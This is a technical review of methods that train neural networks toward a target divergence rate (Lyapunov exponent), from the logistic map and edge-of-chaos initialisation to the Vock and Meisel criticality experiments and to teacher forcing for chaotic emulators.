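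In a simulated task, an agent had to visit one place in a walled field, remember that it had done so and then go to another. Shibata's method succeeded in 36 of 40 runs (90%), compared with about 40% for a conventional method that explores with random numbers. But the conventional method also succeeded in 36 runs once Shibata added the minimum sensitivity to it. The minimum is therefore a likely reason for the higher success rate, and it helps even without chaotic exploration. *Sensitivity* (Shibata, 2020) had already introduced this minimum for ordinary supervised learning.

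Controlling each neuron's sensitivity does not fix the network's divergence rate. Suppose two neurons have a Jacobian with rows (0.92, 0.92) and (−0.92, −0.92). Each row has length 1.3, as the rule requires, but applying this matrix twice gives zero, so every tiny perturbation disappears after two steps. Shibata instead starts the network with strong recurrent weights to make it chaotic and uses the rule to keep it from settling down.

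Shibata speculates that exploration of this kind could grow into thinking, and asks other researchers to halt the work because of the danger to humanity. The experiments cover two small simulated tasks, so they provide little evidence that such exploration could become thinking or that the work is dangerous.

### The logistic map

A target has its own stopping point, but training may not get there. The logistic map shows why with a single parameter:

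x′ = r x (1 − x)

For r between 0 and 4, x stays between 0 and 1. The map's slope at x is r(1 − 2x), so the divergence rate is the long-run average of ln |r(1 − 2x)|.

| r | Long-run behaviour | Divergence rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | settles at 0.6 | −0.69 |
| 3 | border between one resting value and two | 0 |
| 3.1 | alternates between two values | −0.26 |
| 3.7 | chaotic | 0.35 |
| 3.8 | chaotic | 0.43 |
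| 3.83 | repeats three values | −0.37 |
| 3.9 | chaotic | 0.5 |
| 4 | chaotic | 0.69 (ln 2) |

The rate does not rise steadily with r. Chaos begins at about 3.57, but a window between 3.83 and 3.86 opens with a stable cycle of three values. There are infinitely many such windows, most of them extremely narrow. Mathematicians have proved that every interval between 3.57 and 4 contains values of r with a negative rate, and that values of r with a positive rate still make up a nonzero share of the range.

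One target can therefore have many more solutions than it had for the single tanh neuron. The rate is −0.5 at r = 0.607, where x dies out, at r = 1.393 and 2.607, where x settles at a positive value, and at r = 3.152 and 3.317, where x alternates between two values. It is also −0.5 at two or more values of r in every window.

Gradient descent can also stop before it reaches the target exponent. Suppose the target is λ = 0.5 and training starts from r = 2.5. The loss (λ − 0.5)² falls from 1.42 at the start to 0.37 at r = 2.9 and 0.25 at r = 3, then rises to 0.58 at r = 3.1. Training with small steps will therefore get stuck near r = 3, although a value near 3.9 would meet the target.

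Starting in the chaotic range creates a different problem, because the influence of early steps on the estimate grows along the run, as in gradient flossing. Here it grows by a factor of about 10²¹ over 100 steps at a rate of 0.5. The derivative of the estimate is therefore enormous and may have either sign, even though the rate rises by only about 0.15 between r = 3.7 and r = 3.9. The exact rate has no derivative at a chaotic value of r, because ranges of r with negative rates lie arbitrarily close to it.

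Maximising the rate would also favour trajectories that escape to minus infinity. The highest rate in the table is ln 2, at r = 4, but just above 4 almost every trajectory escapes. With r = 4.1 and a starting value of 0.45, x is about −812 after six steps, and the next step multiplies a perturbation by about 6,700. The estimated rate over these seven steps is 2.9, over four times the maximum for bounded motion. With a target of 0.5, this rate would be a large error.

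These difficulties do not affect every chaotic map. The tent map, x′ = a × min(x, 1 − x), has a slope of a or −a everywhere, so its rate is ln a for a between 1 and 2. It has no windows, and a target rate of 0.5 has one solution in that range, a ≈ 1.65. A direct connection and one ReLU unit can compute the map. The windows of the logistic map come from its smooth top, where the slope is zero and perturbations almost disappear. Networks with smooth activation functions can fold their states in the same smooth way.

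### Switching chaos on and off in the 1990s

Researchers in Japan met the same obstacle decades before gradient flossing. In *Chaos Control on Universal Learning Network* (1996), Koga, Hirasawa and colleagues trained a recurrent network to bring its largest exponent closer to a desired value. The exponent depends on the network's first derivatives, so gradient descent needs second derivatives, and they developed a method for computing them. Gradients alone were still unreliable because the exponent was so sensitive to small parameter changes and the loss had many local minima, so they added a random search.

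Hirasawa, Wang and colleagues (1999), in *Chaos Control using Universal Learning Network*, combine gradient descent with random search. Whenever a gradient step increased the loss, the program changed the parameters at random within a fixed range until the loss fell below its previous value, then resumed gradient descent. They tested this method on a network of three fully connected units with the loss (λ − target)².

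With a target of +3, the exponent rose from −0.859 at epoch 5 to −0.038 at epoch 50, 0.215 at epoch 450 and 0.359 at epoch 1,150. The network became chaotic, but its exponent stayed far below the target. A second test started from a chaotic network with an exponent of 0.213 and used a target of −3. After 2,000 epochs the exponent was −2.434, and the network settled to rest.

A rate of 3 would require perturbations to grow 20-fold at every step. The units used a sigmoid function, whose slope is at most 1/4, so even one derivative of 20 between two units would need a weight and slope parameter whose product is at least 80. The weights started between −2 and 2. With a target this far above what the network can reach, the gradient always points towards a higher rate, so the objective in effect maximises the rate. As expected, the weights and slope parameters grew along with the exponent. The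 experiment shows that training can switch chaos on and off, but it is a poor test of whether training can set a specific positive rate. Hirasawa and colleagues describe optimisation at positive rates as fairly difficult.

The calculations were also slow. Homma, Sakai and colleagues (1999), in *神経回路網ダイナミクスの複雑さの制御法* (roughly, "a method for controlling the complexity of neural network dynamics"), report that their precise gradient method takes time proportional to N⁵T for N neurons and T time steps, so a network of 100 neurons would take 100,000 times as long as one of 10. Their approximation takes time proportional to N², but it controls the exponent only under a restriction. Combined with ordinary training, their control method let networks learn both a time series and its exponent.

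### Fitting a whole set of exponents

Silk and colleagues used no gradients and worked with systems of a few equations instead of neural networks. Their method, the unscented Kalman filter, keeps a probability distribution over the parameters. In each round, it computes the exponents at a small set of parameter settings chosen to represent that distribution, compares them with the target and adjusts the distribution. For n parameters, this takes 2n + 1 estimates of the exponents per round. That is 7 for the three parameters of the Lorenz system but 2,001 for a network of 1,000 weights, where backpropagation would compute every derivative in one backward pass.

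They tested it on the Lorenz system, which has three parameters. The target was the set of published exponents for the standard parameter values of 10, 28 and 2.67, which are 0.906, 0 and −14.57. One run found the parameters 10.2, 29.2 and 2.45, with exponents of 0.899, 0.0003 and −14.6, so an automatic method can meet a positive target.

The program that estimated the exponents was inexact, so the precision of the fit warrants some caution. For the standard parameters, the program gave 0.886 and −15.2 instead of the published 0.906 and −14.57. These errors are larger than the gap between the fitted system and its target.

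Without limits on the parameters, the method also found other settings with indistinguishable exponents. This is expected, because the target contains only two useful numbers for three parameters. The other exponent is always zero in a bounded continuous-time system that never comes to rest, since a displacement along the trajectory neither grows nor shrinks on average.

In another test, Silk and colleagues set very high targets for a system with four variables and six parameters. The largest exponents previously reported for this system were between 10.8 and 13.0. Their search found 31.8, with a second positive exponent of 16.8. They describe this as driving the system towards stronger chaos, which is again closer to maximising a rate than to fixing one. In these equations, doubling all six parameters makes the system run twice as fast and doubles every exponent, while the states stay bounded.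 The exponents can therefore be raised without limit unless the designer restricts the parameters.

### Networks trained only on their exponents

Benati and colleagues brought back gradient training for a small neural network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. The network mapped a point in three dimensions to the next point, which became its next input. The loss depended only on the Lyapunov exponents of the resulting sequence. They show three trained networks whose trajectories stay bounded over a million steps, with largest exponents of 0.104, 0.191 and 0.235. Perturbations double about every 6.7, 3.6 and 2.9 steps respectively.

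Gradient descent can therefore make a small network chaotic, and different training runs can give different positive rates. This does not show whether training can hit a chosen rate. Benati and colleagues write that they imposed target values on the exponents, but they give neither the values nor the loss formula for this experiment, so nobody can check how close the three networks came. They also do not report how many runs failed. A loss that accepted any positive rate could have produced the same three results.

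Their second requirement, that the sum of all the exponents be negative, does not keep the trajectories bounded, although they say it does. A negative sum means only that volumes shrink. The two-axis map with growth factors 1.2 and 0.5 has exponents that add up to about −0.51, yet its states grow without limit along the first axis. The bound has to come from the network itself, for example from an activation function that flattens out.

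In the paper's experiment with changing data, the penalty targets a divergence rate of zero, so the lower prediction error is not evidence about positive targets. The paper does not report the rates that the penalised networks reached, so we cannot tell how close they came to zero.

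## The case for a divergence rate near zero

Most methods that set a target for the divergence rate choose zero, and the argument for that choice has three steps. Signals can travel forward through many layers, and error signals can travel back, only if perturbations neither die out nor explode on the way. If this condition matters for learning, networks that perform better should have rates closer to zero. And if a rate near zero causes good performance rather than just accompanying it, pushing a network's rate towards zero should improve its performance.

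Theory supports the claim about signals, at least for untrained networks. The claims about trained networks rest mainly on experiments in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025).

### The growth factor of a random layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how much one layer of a random network stretches a perturbation. Take layers of N units whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and whose offsets, called biases, have variance σ_b². Let h be the list of numbers that enter the activation function φ in one layer. A tiny perturbation u of h becomes, at unit i of the next layer,

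u′ᵢ = Wᵢ₁ φ′(h₁) u₁ + Wᵢ₂ φ′(h₂) u₂ + …

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Now square this sum and average it over the random weights. Products of two different weights average to zero, and each squared weight averages to σ_w²/N. Adding up all N units of the next layer gives

‖u′‖² = σ_w² × (φ′(h₁)² u₁² + φ′(h₂)² u₂² + …)

If u points in a random direction, each uⱼ² is on average ‖u‖²/N. The squared length of the perturbation therefore grows by the factor

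χ = σ_w² × (average of φ′(h)² over the units)

In a wide network, the entries of h follow a bell curve around zero, and their variance settles within about four layers, so χ is the same in all later layers. Perturbations shrink if χ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Since χ is the factor by which a perturbation's squared length changes at each layer, the divergence rate per layer is half the logarithm of χ, which is zero at the critical value χ = 1. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) uses this relation to check its measurements.

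For example, a tanh network without biases and with σ_w² = 0.9 shrinks its signals towards zero, where tanh has slope 1, so χ is 0.9. After 100 layers, a perturbation has 0.5% of its original length. With χ = 1.1, a perturbation grows 117-fold over the same number of layers, as long as it stays small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

Backpropagation multiplies by the same slopes and by the transposed weights, so χ also governs the gradient. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, where the gradient vanished or exploded over many orders of magnitude. They also defined a depth scale for χ below 1, which is the number of layers over which two different inputs become e times more alike:

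ξ = −1 / ln χ

"Deep Information Propagation" reports training networks of up to about 6ξ layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With χ = 0.9, ξ is 9.5, so the limit is about 57 layers. At χ = 1 the limit disappears. The paper could not explain the factor of six, but it held for both datasets, two optimisers and different training times.

Dropout removes the critical point. It switches off different units on each pass, so even two copies of the same input drift apart, and no choice of weights preserves their similarity exactly. Switching off only 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

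### Choosing among critical networks

Many combinations of weight and bias variance give χ = 1. A tanh network is critical with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, and also with σ_w² = 1.95 and σ_b² = 0.09. In the second case, stronger signals reach flatter parts of tanh, so the average squared slope falls to about 0.51 and offsets the larger weight variance. Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, point out that critical networks are hard to train unless the bias variance is very small. In their experiments with 300 layers of 300 units, learning set in where signal strength was most sensitive to the weight variance, and this sensitivity predicted success better than closeness to the critical point. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) likewise concluded that starting at χ = 1 is necessary but not sufficient for the best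 trainability.

Part of the reason is that χ describes tiny differences only. Let ε be 1 minus the correlation between two inputs. At χ = 1, an initial ε₀ becomes, after ℓ layers of a very wide network,

ε₀ / (1 + κ ε₀ ℓ)

where κ is larger the more the signals reach the curved parts of the activation function. With κ = 0.0625 and 96 layers, a pair of inputs with ε₀ = 0.5 ends at 0.125, while a pair with ε₀ = 0.005 stays at 0.0049. The first pair was 100 times as far apart as the second, and is now only 26 times as far apart. A network that is almost linear avoids this compression but can't compute much. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, recommends the most nonlinear network that compresses the range of ε by no more than a factor of e over its whole depth.

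*The Nonlinearity Coefficient (2021)* raises the more basic objection that this literature never defines the "signal" that is supposed to propagate. The equations show when the correlation between inputs survives, but showing that learning needs this takes a further argument. The training experiments provide part of that argument, but only for plain networks without the usual safeguards.

### The critical point of a real network

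The formula for χ assumes infinitely wide layers. In a narrow network, the growth factor varies randomly from layer to layer, which pushes the typical rate below zero even when the average factor is exactly 1. Caesar gives an example in which each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance stays the same, but in a typical network it falls by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. In a tanh network of width 64, the squared distance typically shrinks 14-fold over 100 layers on the line where infinite-width theory predicts no change.

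For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, the weight variance has to rise by about 8/N to bring the typical rate back to zero. *Optimal Initialization in Depth (2026)* derives the corresponding correction for leaky ReLU networks, whose units pass on a fraction of each negative input, and proves that standard initial weights give narrow networks of this type a negative exponent.

For each of several initialisation rules, Caesar trained 100 networks of width 64 for two passes through MNIST, without normalisation or residual connections. The table gives their average test accuracy in percent. The networks in the "critical" rows also use Caesar's recommended degree of nonlinearity and smaller weights in the first layer.

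| Initial weights | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default, σ_w² = 1/3 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| LeCun's rule, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| He's rule, σ_w² = 2 | 93.9 | 56.7 |
| Critical for infinite width | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| Critical for width 64 | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| Orthogonal, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Orthogonal, critical for width 64 | 95.8 | 95.5 |

A network that answers "1" for every digit scores 11.4%. The starting point clearly matters in the deep networks, but a divergence rate close to zero was enough. The exact correction for width does not matter, because the 1.0-point difference between the two critical rules with ordinary random weights is within the statistical error. In a separate test on images of clothing, tuning the weight variance by trial and error led to values around 1.31, the critical value for a tanh network of this width without biases, rather than 1.

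Setting the rate of the fastest-growing direction to zero also leaves most other directions decaying. Clark's theory of large random recurrent networks gives the rates for all directions, called Lyapunov exponents. The method multiplies every Jacobian by e^(−s), which lowers all the exponents by s, and counts the directions that now shrink. Their original exponents were below s, so repeating the count for every s gives the full distribution.

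Chaos begins in these networks when the coupling strength g, the counterpart of σ_w, exceeds 1. Below that value the network settles to rest, and the exponents can be calculated from the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, which evenly fill a disc of radius g. If the state carries over from step to step only through the weights, the fraction of exponents below s is e^(2s)/g². At g = 1 the largest exponent is zero, but only 2% of the exponents lie above −0.01 and half are below −0.35. A network of 1,000 units at this value therefore keeps more than two thirds of a perturbation over 40 steps in only about 20 directions. This agrees with Engelken's finding that longer delays require training to move more exponents towards zero.

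Above g = 1, the entropy rate per neuron and the share of dimensions that the motion fills both rise gradually from zero. A network slightly above this critical point is therefore only weakly chaotic. Clark's networks are untrained and receive no input, so the theory describes a starting point for training.

### Eighty image classifiers

Training changes the weights, so a theory of random networks cannot predict the divergence rate of a good trained network. Vock and Meisel examined 80 ImageNet classifiers from a public collection, ranging from early convolutional networks to vision transformers. For each network, they computed the largest finite-time exponent from image to class scores, λ = (log Λ)/m, where Λ is the worst-case growth factor and m is the number of modules. All 80 networks had positive rates, and the more accurate ones had rates closer to zero. Over the past decade, accuracy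 rose with the year of publication (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match in order), while the rate fell (−0.46). Vock and Meisel infer that a decade of trial and error has unintentionally moved networks towards criticality.

A network can be exactly critical in the sense of Poole and colleagues (χ = 1) and still have a positive λ, because χ averages growth over all directions, whereas Λ is the growth in the worst one. For a very wide linear network with nine layers of random weights and χ = 1, random-matrix theory gives Λ ≈ 5.1, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.18.

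Depth is a confounder. Dividing by m gives a deeper network a smaller rate for the same total growth, as with Kent's two ResNets. Since deeper networks are usually more accurate, accuracy and λ could be negatively correlated even if sensitivity had nothing to do with accuracy.

Vock and Meisel anticipated this objection and found that the undivided factor Λ also correlated negatively with accuracy. They then fitted regressions that gave each of 21 architecture families its own baseline. The number of modules and the number of weights explained 7% to 20% of the variation in accuracy, while the divergence rate and a second measure of critical dynamics, based on the ratio of output activity to input activity, explained 32% to 50%. The best regression included all four quantities. Depth alone is therefore unlikely to account for the correlation.

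Normalisation and residual connections are harder to rule out. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) shows that a suitable combination of layer normalisation and residual connections makes a network critical whatever its initial weights. To see why residual connections have this effect, suppose that a block shrinks perturbations to a tenth of their length. In a plain network, a perturbation's squared length falls 100-fold at each layer. If each layer instead adds the block's output to its input, and the perturbations in the two are unrelated in direction, the squared length grows by 1% per layer, or 2.7-fold over 100 layers.

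Modern architectures thus have divergence rates near zero by design. Vock and Meisel interpret this as an explanation for the architectures' success. But the components that keep the rate small may also help in other ways, in which case the small rate would be a side effect. The baselines for each family remove only part of this confounding, because networks within a family also differ in training data, image size and training procedure.

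Comparing the same architectures under two training recipes comes closer to a controlled experiment. The newer recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points and lowered Λ in most networks, but the median change in Λ was only −0.27, while the middle half of the changes spanned 17.7. The newer recipe also includes label smoothing, which trains the network to give less extreme scores. Less extreme scores tend to make the Jacobian smaller, whether or not this is why accuracy improved.

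The rate of a finite network also depends on the scale of its inputs and outputs. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 changes no decision but adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the logarithm of Λ. This raises λ by only 0.023 in a network with 100 modules, but by 0.77 in one with three layers. A classifier's rate alone therefore cannot determine its accuracy. A Lyapunov exponent over an infinitely long run does not have this problem, because the contribution of any fixed factor shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

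### Networks that move away from zero as they learn

If training worked by bringing networks towards criticality, the divergence rate should fall towards zero during a successful run. Instead, it moved away from zero in the most accurate of the MNIST networks that Vock and Meisel trained in 2026, and in the Pythia language models that Farid measured. In Pythia-70M, the rate had reached its final range by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the stretching within individual layers was still increasing at the last checkpoint.

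Ghavasieh and colleagues expect training to move a network away from the critical point, because a task introduces scales of its own, such as the typical distance between classes. On this view, criticality helps a network begin learning but is unlikely to remain after training.

The findings weaken the argument that, because of the correlation across ImageNet models, training should hold the rate at zero. They do not directly contradict the correlation itself, since better networks can have lower rates across architectures even if the rate rises during each training run.

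### Training towards zero

To test that recommendation, Vock and Meisel added the penalty α(λ − r)², where r is the target rate, to the cross-entropy loss. They first trained a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units on MNIST, using targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 and seven values of α between 0.01 and 500. Each run lasted 200 passes through the data, and they repeated every setting five times. Without the penalty, the rate was positive for all four ways of initialising the weights. The penalty kept the rate near zero and significantly improved accuracy for all four. Accuracy was highest at a rate of zero.

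The result also depended on the strength of the penalty. Accuracy peaked when the penalty changed the rate gently, and strong corrections lowered accuracy even though they brought the rate to its target. Engelken saw a similar loss when flossing continued throughout training. Two networks with the same rate can therefore differ in accuracy, depending on how strongly training corrected the rate.

In a network this shallow, the penalty probably does not control a divergence rate in any meaningful sense. With three layers of weights, targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 correspond to worst-case growth factors of 0.55, 1 and 1.8 between image and scores. The penalty then works like the one for Wasserstein GANs, which pushes the slope of the network towards 1. The rate also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Vock and Meisel mapped pixel values to the range from −1 to 1. With a range from 0 to 1, the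 same network would have a Jacobian twice as large and a rate higher by (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23, which is more than the 0.2 between neighbouring targets. The choice of units may therefore partly explain why a rate of zero worked best.

Ordinary Jacobian penalties, such as that of Hoffman and colleagues, also reduce Λ, so they would be a natural comparison. An experiment that matched the two kinds of penalty for their effect on Λ could show whether targeting zero has any further benefit.

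### Learning a long series of tasks

The second experiment concerned loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after it has learned many others. The network had to distinguish two classes of small ImageNet images, then two others, and so on for 2,000 tasks. Under ordinary training, accuracy declined and the divergence rate rose well above zero.

Continual backpropagation, an existing remedy, resets a small fraction of the least useful units during training. It prevented the decline in accuracy, and the more units it reset, the closer the divergence rate came to zero. Training with the penalty on λ and no resetting preserved accuracy equally well. When Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against the divergence rate, the results of the two methods fell on one curve.

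Their best evidence that the rate affects accuracy is that two quite different interventions had the same effect on accuracy when they had the same effect on the rate. But both interventions may also have limited the growth of the weights or kept more units active, and either change could preserve plasticity as well as lower the rate. The experiment compared the penalty only with ordinary training and continual backpropagation, so it cannot exclude these explanations. Very strong corrections again reduced accuracy slightly, so the rate's distance from zero was not the only influence on accuracy.

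Some independent work supports the idea that plasticity needs an intermediate divergence rate. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning (2026)* cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who argue that very small and very large finite-time exponents both impair plasticity. It also lists studies in which other popular indicators, including weight size and the number of inactive units, proved unreliable or misleading. A diagnostic based on the divergence rate would need to be tested in the same way.

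### Models trained on their own output

The third experiment examined model collapse, the loss of the original data's variety that can occur when a generative model learns from its own output over many generations. Vock and Meisel trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, on MNIST. They then used it to generate new digits from random codes, and trained the next generation on those digits.

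After 40 generations of ordinary training, a classifier trained on the model's output reached 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. With a penalty that pulled the divergence rates of the encoder and decoder towards zero, accuracy was 94.7%.

The way the collapse unfolded supports the theory less well. The rates started slightly above zero, came close to zero around generations 15 to 25, and then fell abruptly below it as the generated images became identical. Judged by closeness to zero, the model would have seemed healthiest just before it failed.

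The penalty would also prevent this failure for a simpler reason. A decoder that produces the same image for every code has a Jacobian of zero, so λ is minus infinity and the penalty is infinite. Any finite target penalizes a constant output, and so would a minimum sensitivity like the one Yu and colleagues used for robots. Every run of this experiment used a target of zero, so the 94.7% is evidence that preventing insensitivity helps, but not that zero is the right target.

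Vock and Meisel call their method the first principled solution to model collapse, a claim that goes well beyond their experiments. Their MNIST classifier of handwritten digits was small, with about 1.3 million weights, and none of the three experiments involved a language model. They expect the penalty to be feasible for much larger networks but haven't shown that it is.

No independent group appears to have repeated the three training experiments. Vock and Meisel themselves ran the one direct follow-up, in 2026. It used a local rule that ignored the task, so the drop in accuracy does not refute the earlier results, which used a combined loss. Outside their work, the strongest evidence for aiming at zero during training comes from Engelken's delay tasks. The benefit that Benati and colleagues found after an abrupt change in the data has another plausible explanation.

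### Memory at the border and regularisation beyond it

Reservoir computing gives clearer support for operating near the border between order and chaos. Matzner (2017), in *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos*, generated random reservoirs with about 150 neurons and a wide range of weight sizes. Matzner measured memory by how well the trained linear layer could reproduce earlier inputs, summed over all delays. Memory increased as the divergence rate approached zero from below, peaked there and dropped sharply once the rate was positive. Matzner also let an evolutionary algorithm design the recurrent connections. The evolved networks performed better than the random ones and tended to stay close to the border on its ordered side.

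The sharp drop suggests that a designer who wants memory should prefer a slightly negative rate to zero. The networks that learned Engelken's delay tasks also ended with rates slightly below zero.

A positive rate can be useful for other purposes. Bauer, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks*, argue that chaos helps a recurrent network generalise to inputs it has not seen. Their networks are also random reservoirs, but with neurons that switch between two states.

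The predictions of a reservoir's linear readout depend on how similar the network's responses are for each pair of inputs. In a chaotic network, even a tiny difference between two inputs makes the responses noticeably different. After this initial drop, similarity declines smoothly as the inputs move further apart, so related inputs still produce similar responses.

The jump acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting the noise in its training data. Suppose that an input has a similarity of 1 with itself but only 0.9 with an almost identical input. The table of similarities is then a smooth function of the inputs plus 0.1 on the diagonal. Ridge regression, which penalises large readout weights, also adds a constant to the diagonal. Chaos therefore has the same effect here as a ridge penalty of 0.1, even though no penalty was set explicitly. Bauer and colleagues find that this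 arises naturally with two-state neurons, and that strong connections produce a similar effect in networks with continuous outputs.

This theory holds for very large networks whose recurrent weights are untrained. It shows that a network can generalise well with a positive divergence rate, but a designer could get the same regularisation by setting the ridge penalty directly, without reducing the network's memory.

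## Matching the divergence rate of a chaotic system learned from data

A network that learns to imitate a physical system, such as the weather or a turbulent fluid, should reproduce the system's own divergence rate rather than one the designer chooses. Such a network, called an emulator, predicts the next state from the current one and makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as its next input.

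### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The Lorenz system diverges at a rate of about 0.9 per time unit. If a forecast starts with an error of 0.001, the error reaches 1 after

ln(1 / 0.001) / 0.9 ≈ 7.7 time units

even if the model is perfect. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only 2.6 time units. To compare systems, researchers count in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1 divided by the divergence rate, or about 1.1 time units here.

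An emulator with the wrong divergence rate gives the wrong value for this limit. Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. In the Lorenz system, a spread of 0.001 grows to about 0.09 in five time units. In an emulator with a rate of 0.45, it would grow to only 0.0095, so forecasters would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of almost ten.

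Weather services also use these growth rates when they correct a running forecast with new measurements. In *Constraining Chaos*, Platt, Penny and colleagues (2023) wrote that correct rates are crucial for this step, and that nobody had yet shown that neural weather models reproduce them.

### What a small one-step error leaves open

The usual training objective compares the predicted next state with the recorded one. This constrains the network's outputs, but the divergence rate depends on the network's derivatives. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1.

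Short time steps make the problem worse. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, point out that the distance between nearby Lorenz trajectories grows by a factor of only 1.009 in a step of 0.01 time units. An emulator that kept this distance constant would have a divergence rate of zero, yet its error in the relative position of the two states would be only 0.9% of the distance in each step.

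Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on 10,000 states of the Lorenz system. One network predicted the state's rate of change with an average error below 5% on new states, but when run freely, it followed paths that the real system almost never takes. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the divergence rate, was roughly right, but its negative exponent was far from the true value of about −14.5. Matching the divergence rate alone therefore does not ensure that a network follows realistic paths.

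Researchers also compare the fractal dimension of the attractor, the set of states that trajectories settle onto. This dimension describes how much of the state space the attractor fills. A common formula adds up the Lyapunov exponents from the largest down for as long as the sum is not negative, divides the sum by the size of the next exponent, and adds the number of exponents summed. For the Lorenz system this gives 2 + 0.906/14.57 ≈ 2.06, so the attractor is slightly more than a surface. If the negative exponent were −5, the result would be 2.18.

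The long-run distribution, or invariant measure, is the share of time a trajectory spends in each region, and it does not determine the divergence rate. The maps that send x to the fractional part of 2x and of 3x both spread their states evenly between 0 and 1, but their rates are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Adding 0.618 at each step and keeping the fractional part gives the same distribution with a rate of zero. An emulator can therefore match the distribution and still have the wrong rate, so a designer has to check both.

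### Why chaos makes gradients explode

Letting the emulator run freely for many steps during training makes a wrong growth rate show up as a large error, but Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) prove in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that this fails for recurrent networks. If a network has a chaotic attractor, the gradient of the loss at time T grows without limit as T increases, for almost every starting state that leads to the attractor. The theorem covers standard recurrent networks, piecewise-linear ones and gated designs such as the LSTM.

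The proof uses the same link between Lyapunov exponents and gradients as gradient flossing. At a rate of 0.009 per step, the effect of a small change in the state grows about 8,000-fold over 1,000 steps and 5 × 10¹¹-fold over 3,000. Mikhaeil and colleagues also prove that the gradient stays bounded if the network settles into a stable resting state or cycle.

The gradients explode because the late states depend very strongly on the weights, not because of rounding errors. Architectures that guarantee bounded gradients, for example through orthogonal recurrent weights, avoid the problem but cannot produce chaos. Gradient clipping shortens gradients that are too long, but the earliest steps still determine their direction. In tests on chaotic systems, networks trained with clipping did much worse than those trained with the method that Mikhaeil and colleagues propose.

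### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing replaces the network's state with one computed from the data. Doing this at every step cuts off the growing gradient, but the network then learns only from one-step errors. Mikhaeil and colleagues use sparse teacher forcing, which intervenes less often:

1. Estimate the largest exponent λ from the data, once, before training. Set the interval to ln 2 / λ, the time in which a small error doubles.
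2. Compute a starting state from the first observation by inverting the network's linear output layer.
3. Let the network run freely for one interval and compare each output with the data.
4. Replace the state with one computed from the current observation. Backpropagation stops at this point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the sequence, then update the weights.

With a rate of 0.9 and steps of 0.01, the rule gives a forcing interval of 77 steps. The best interval was close to the rule's prediction on simulated systems and on a temperature record from Jena, Germany. An LSTM reproduced the Lorenz attractor when forced every 30 steps but not when forced every 5 or 200. Cutting the sequence into windows of the same length without resetting the state to the data ruined the results, so the resets matter as well as the shorter gradient.

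Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, apply a weaker correction at every step. The network continues from the blend

(1 − α) × its own state + α × the state computed from the data

where α lies between 0 and 1. The blend multiplies every Jacobian by 1 − α. If no Jacobian stretches a perturbation by more than a factor σ, setting α = 1 − 1/σ keeps the gradient bounded for sequences of any length. For σ = 1.25, α is 0.2, and each step stretches by at most 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

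This method needs no estimate of the exponent. The worst-case value of α was too large in practice, so Hess and colleagues start with α = 1 and lower it during training towards a value based on the average growth along a sequence. If perturbations grow by a factor of 1.009 per step on average, this value is about 0.009.

After training, the designer switches the forcing off, and the network can then behave chaotically. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes both kinds of forcing as minimising a loss for a modified system. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the free-running network behaves correctly.

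Hess and colleagues tested this on recordings of a human heart and a human brain. The table gives medians over 20 training runs, and lower is better in every column. The mismatch is the difference between the long-run distributions of the model and the data.

| Method | Heart: mismatch | Heart: 20-step error | Brain: mismatch | Brain: 20-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised forcing | 4.3 | 0.0024 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
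| Sparse forcing | 7.1 | 0.005 | 14 | 0.25 |
| LSTM, shortened backpropagation | 15.2 | 0.025 | 30 | 0.92 |
| Neural ODE | 12.2 | 0.41 | 20 | 0.55 |

On the brain data, sparse forcing gave the best short forecasts of the four methods but a much worse long-run distribution than generalised forcing. Hess and colleagues set sparse forcing's interval by the ln 2 / λ rule without tuning, so a better interval might narrow the gap. These scores do not measure the divergence rate.

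### Long sequences in parallel

A recurrent network normally computes its states one after another, so training time grows in proportion to sequence length. An existing algorithm, DEER, guesses all the states at once and then corrects the guess in rounds. Each round solves a linear problem that a graphics processor can spread over all time steps. On a chaotic network, the corrections explode, and the algorithm may need as many rounds as there are time steps.

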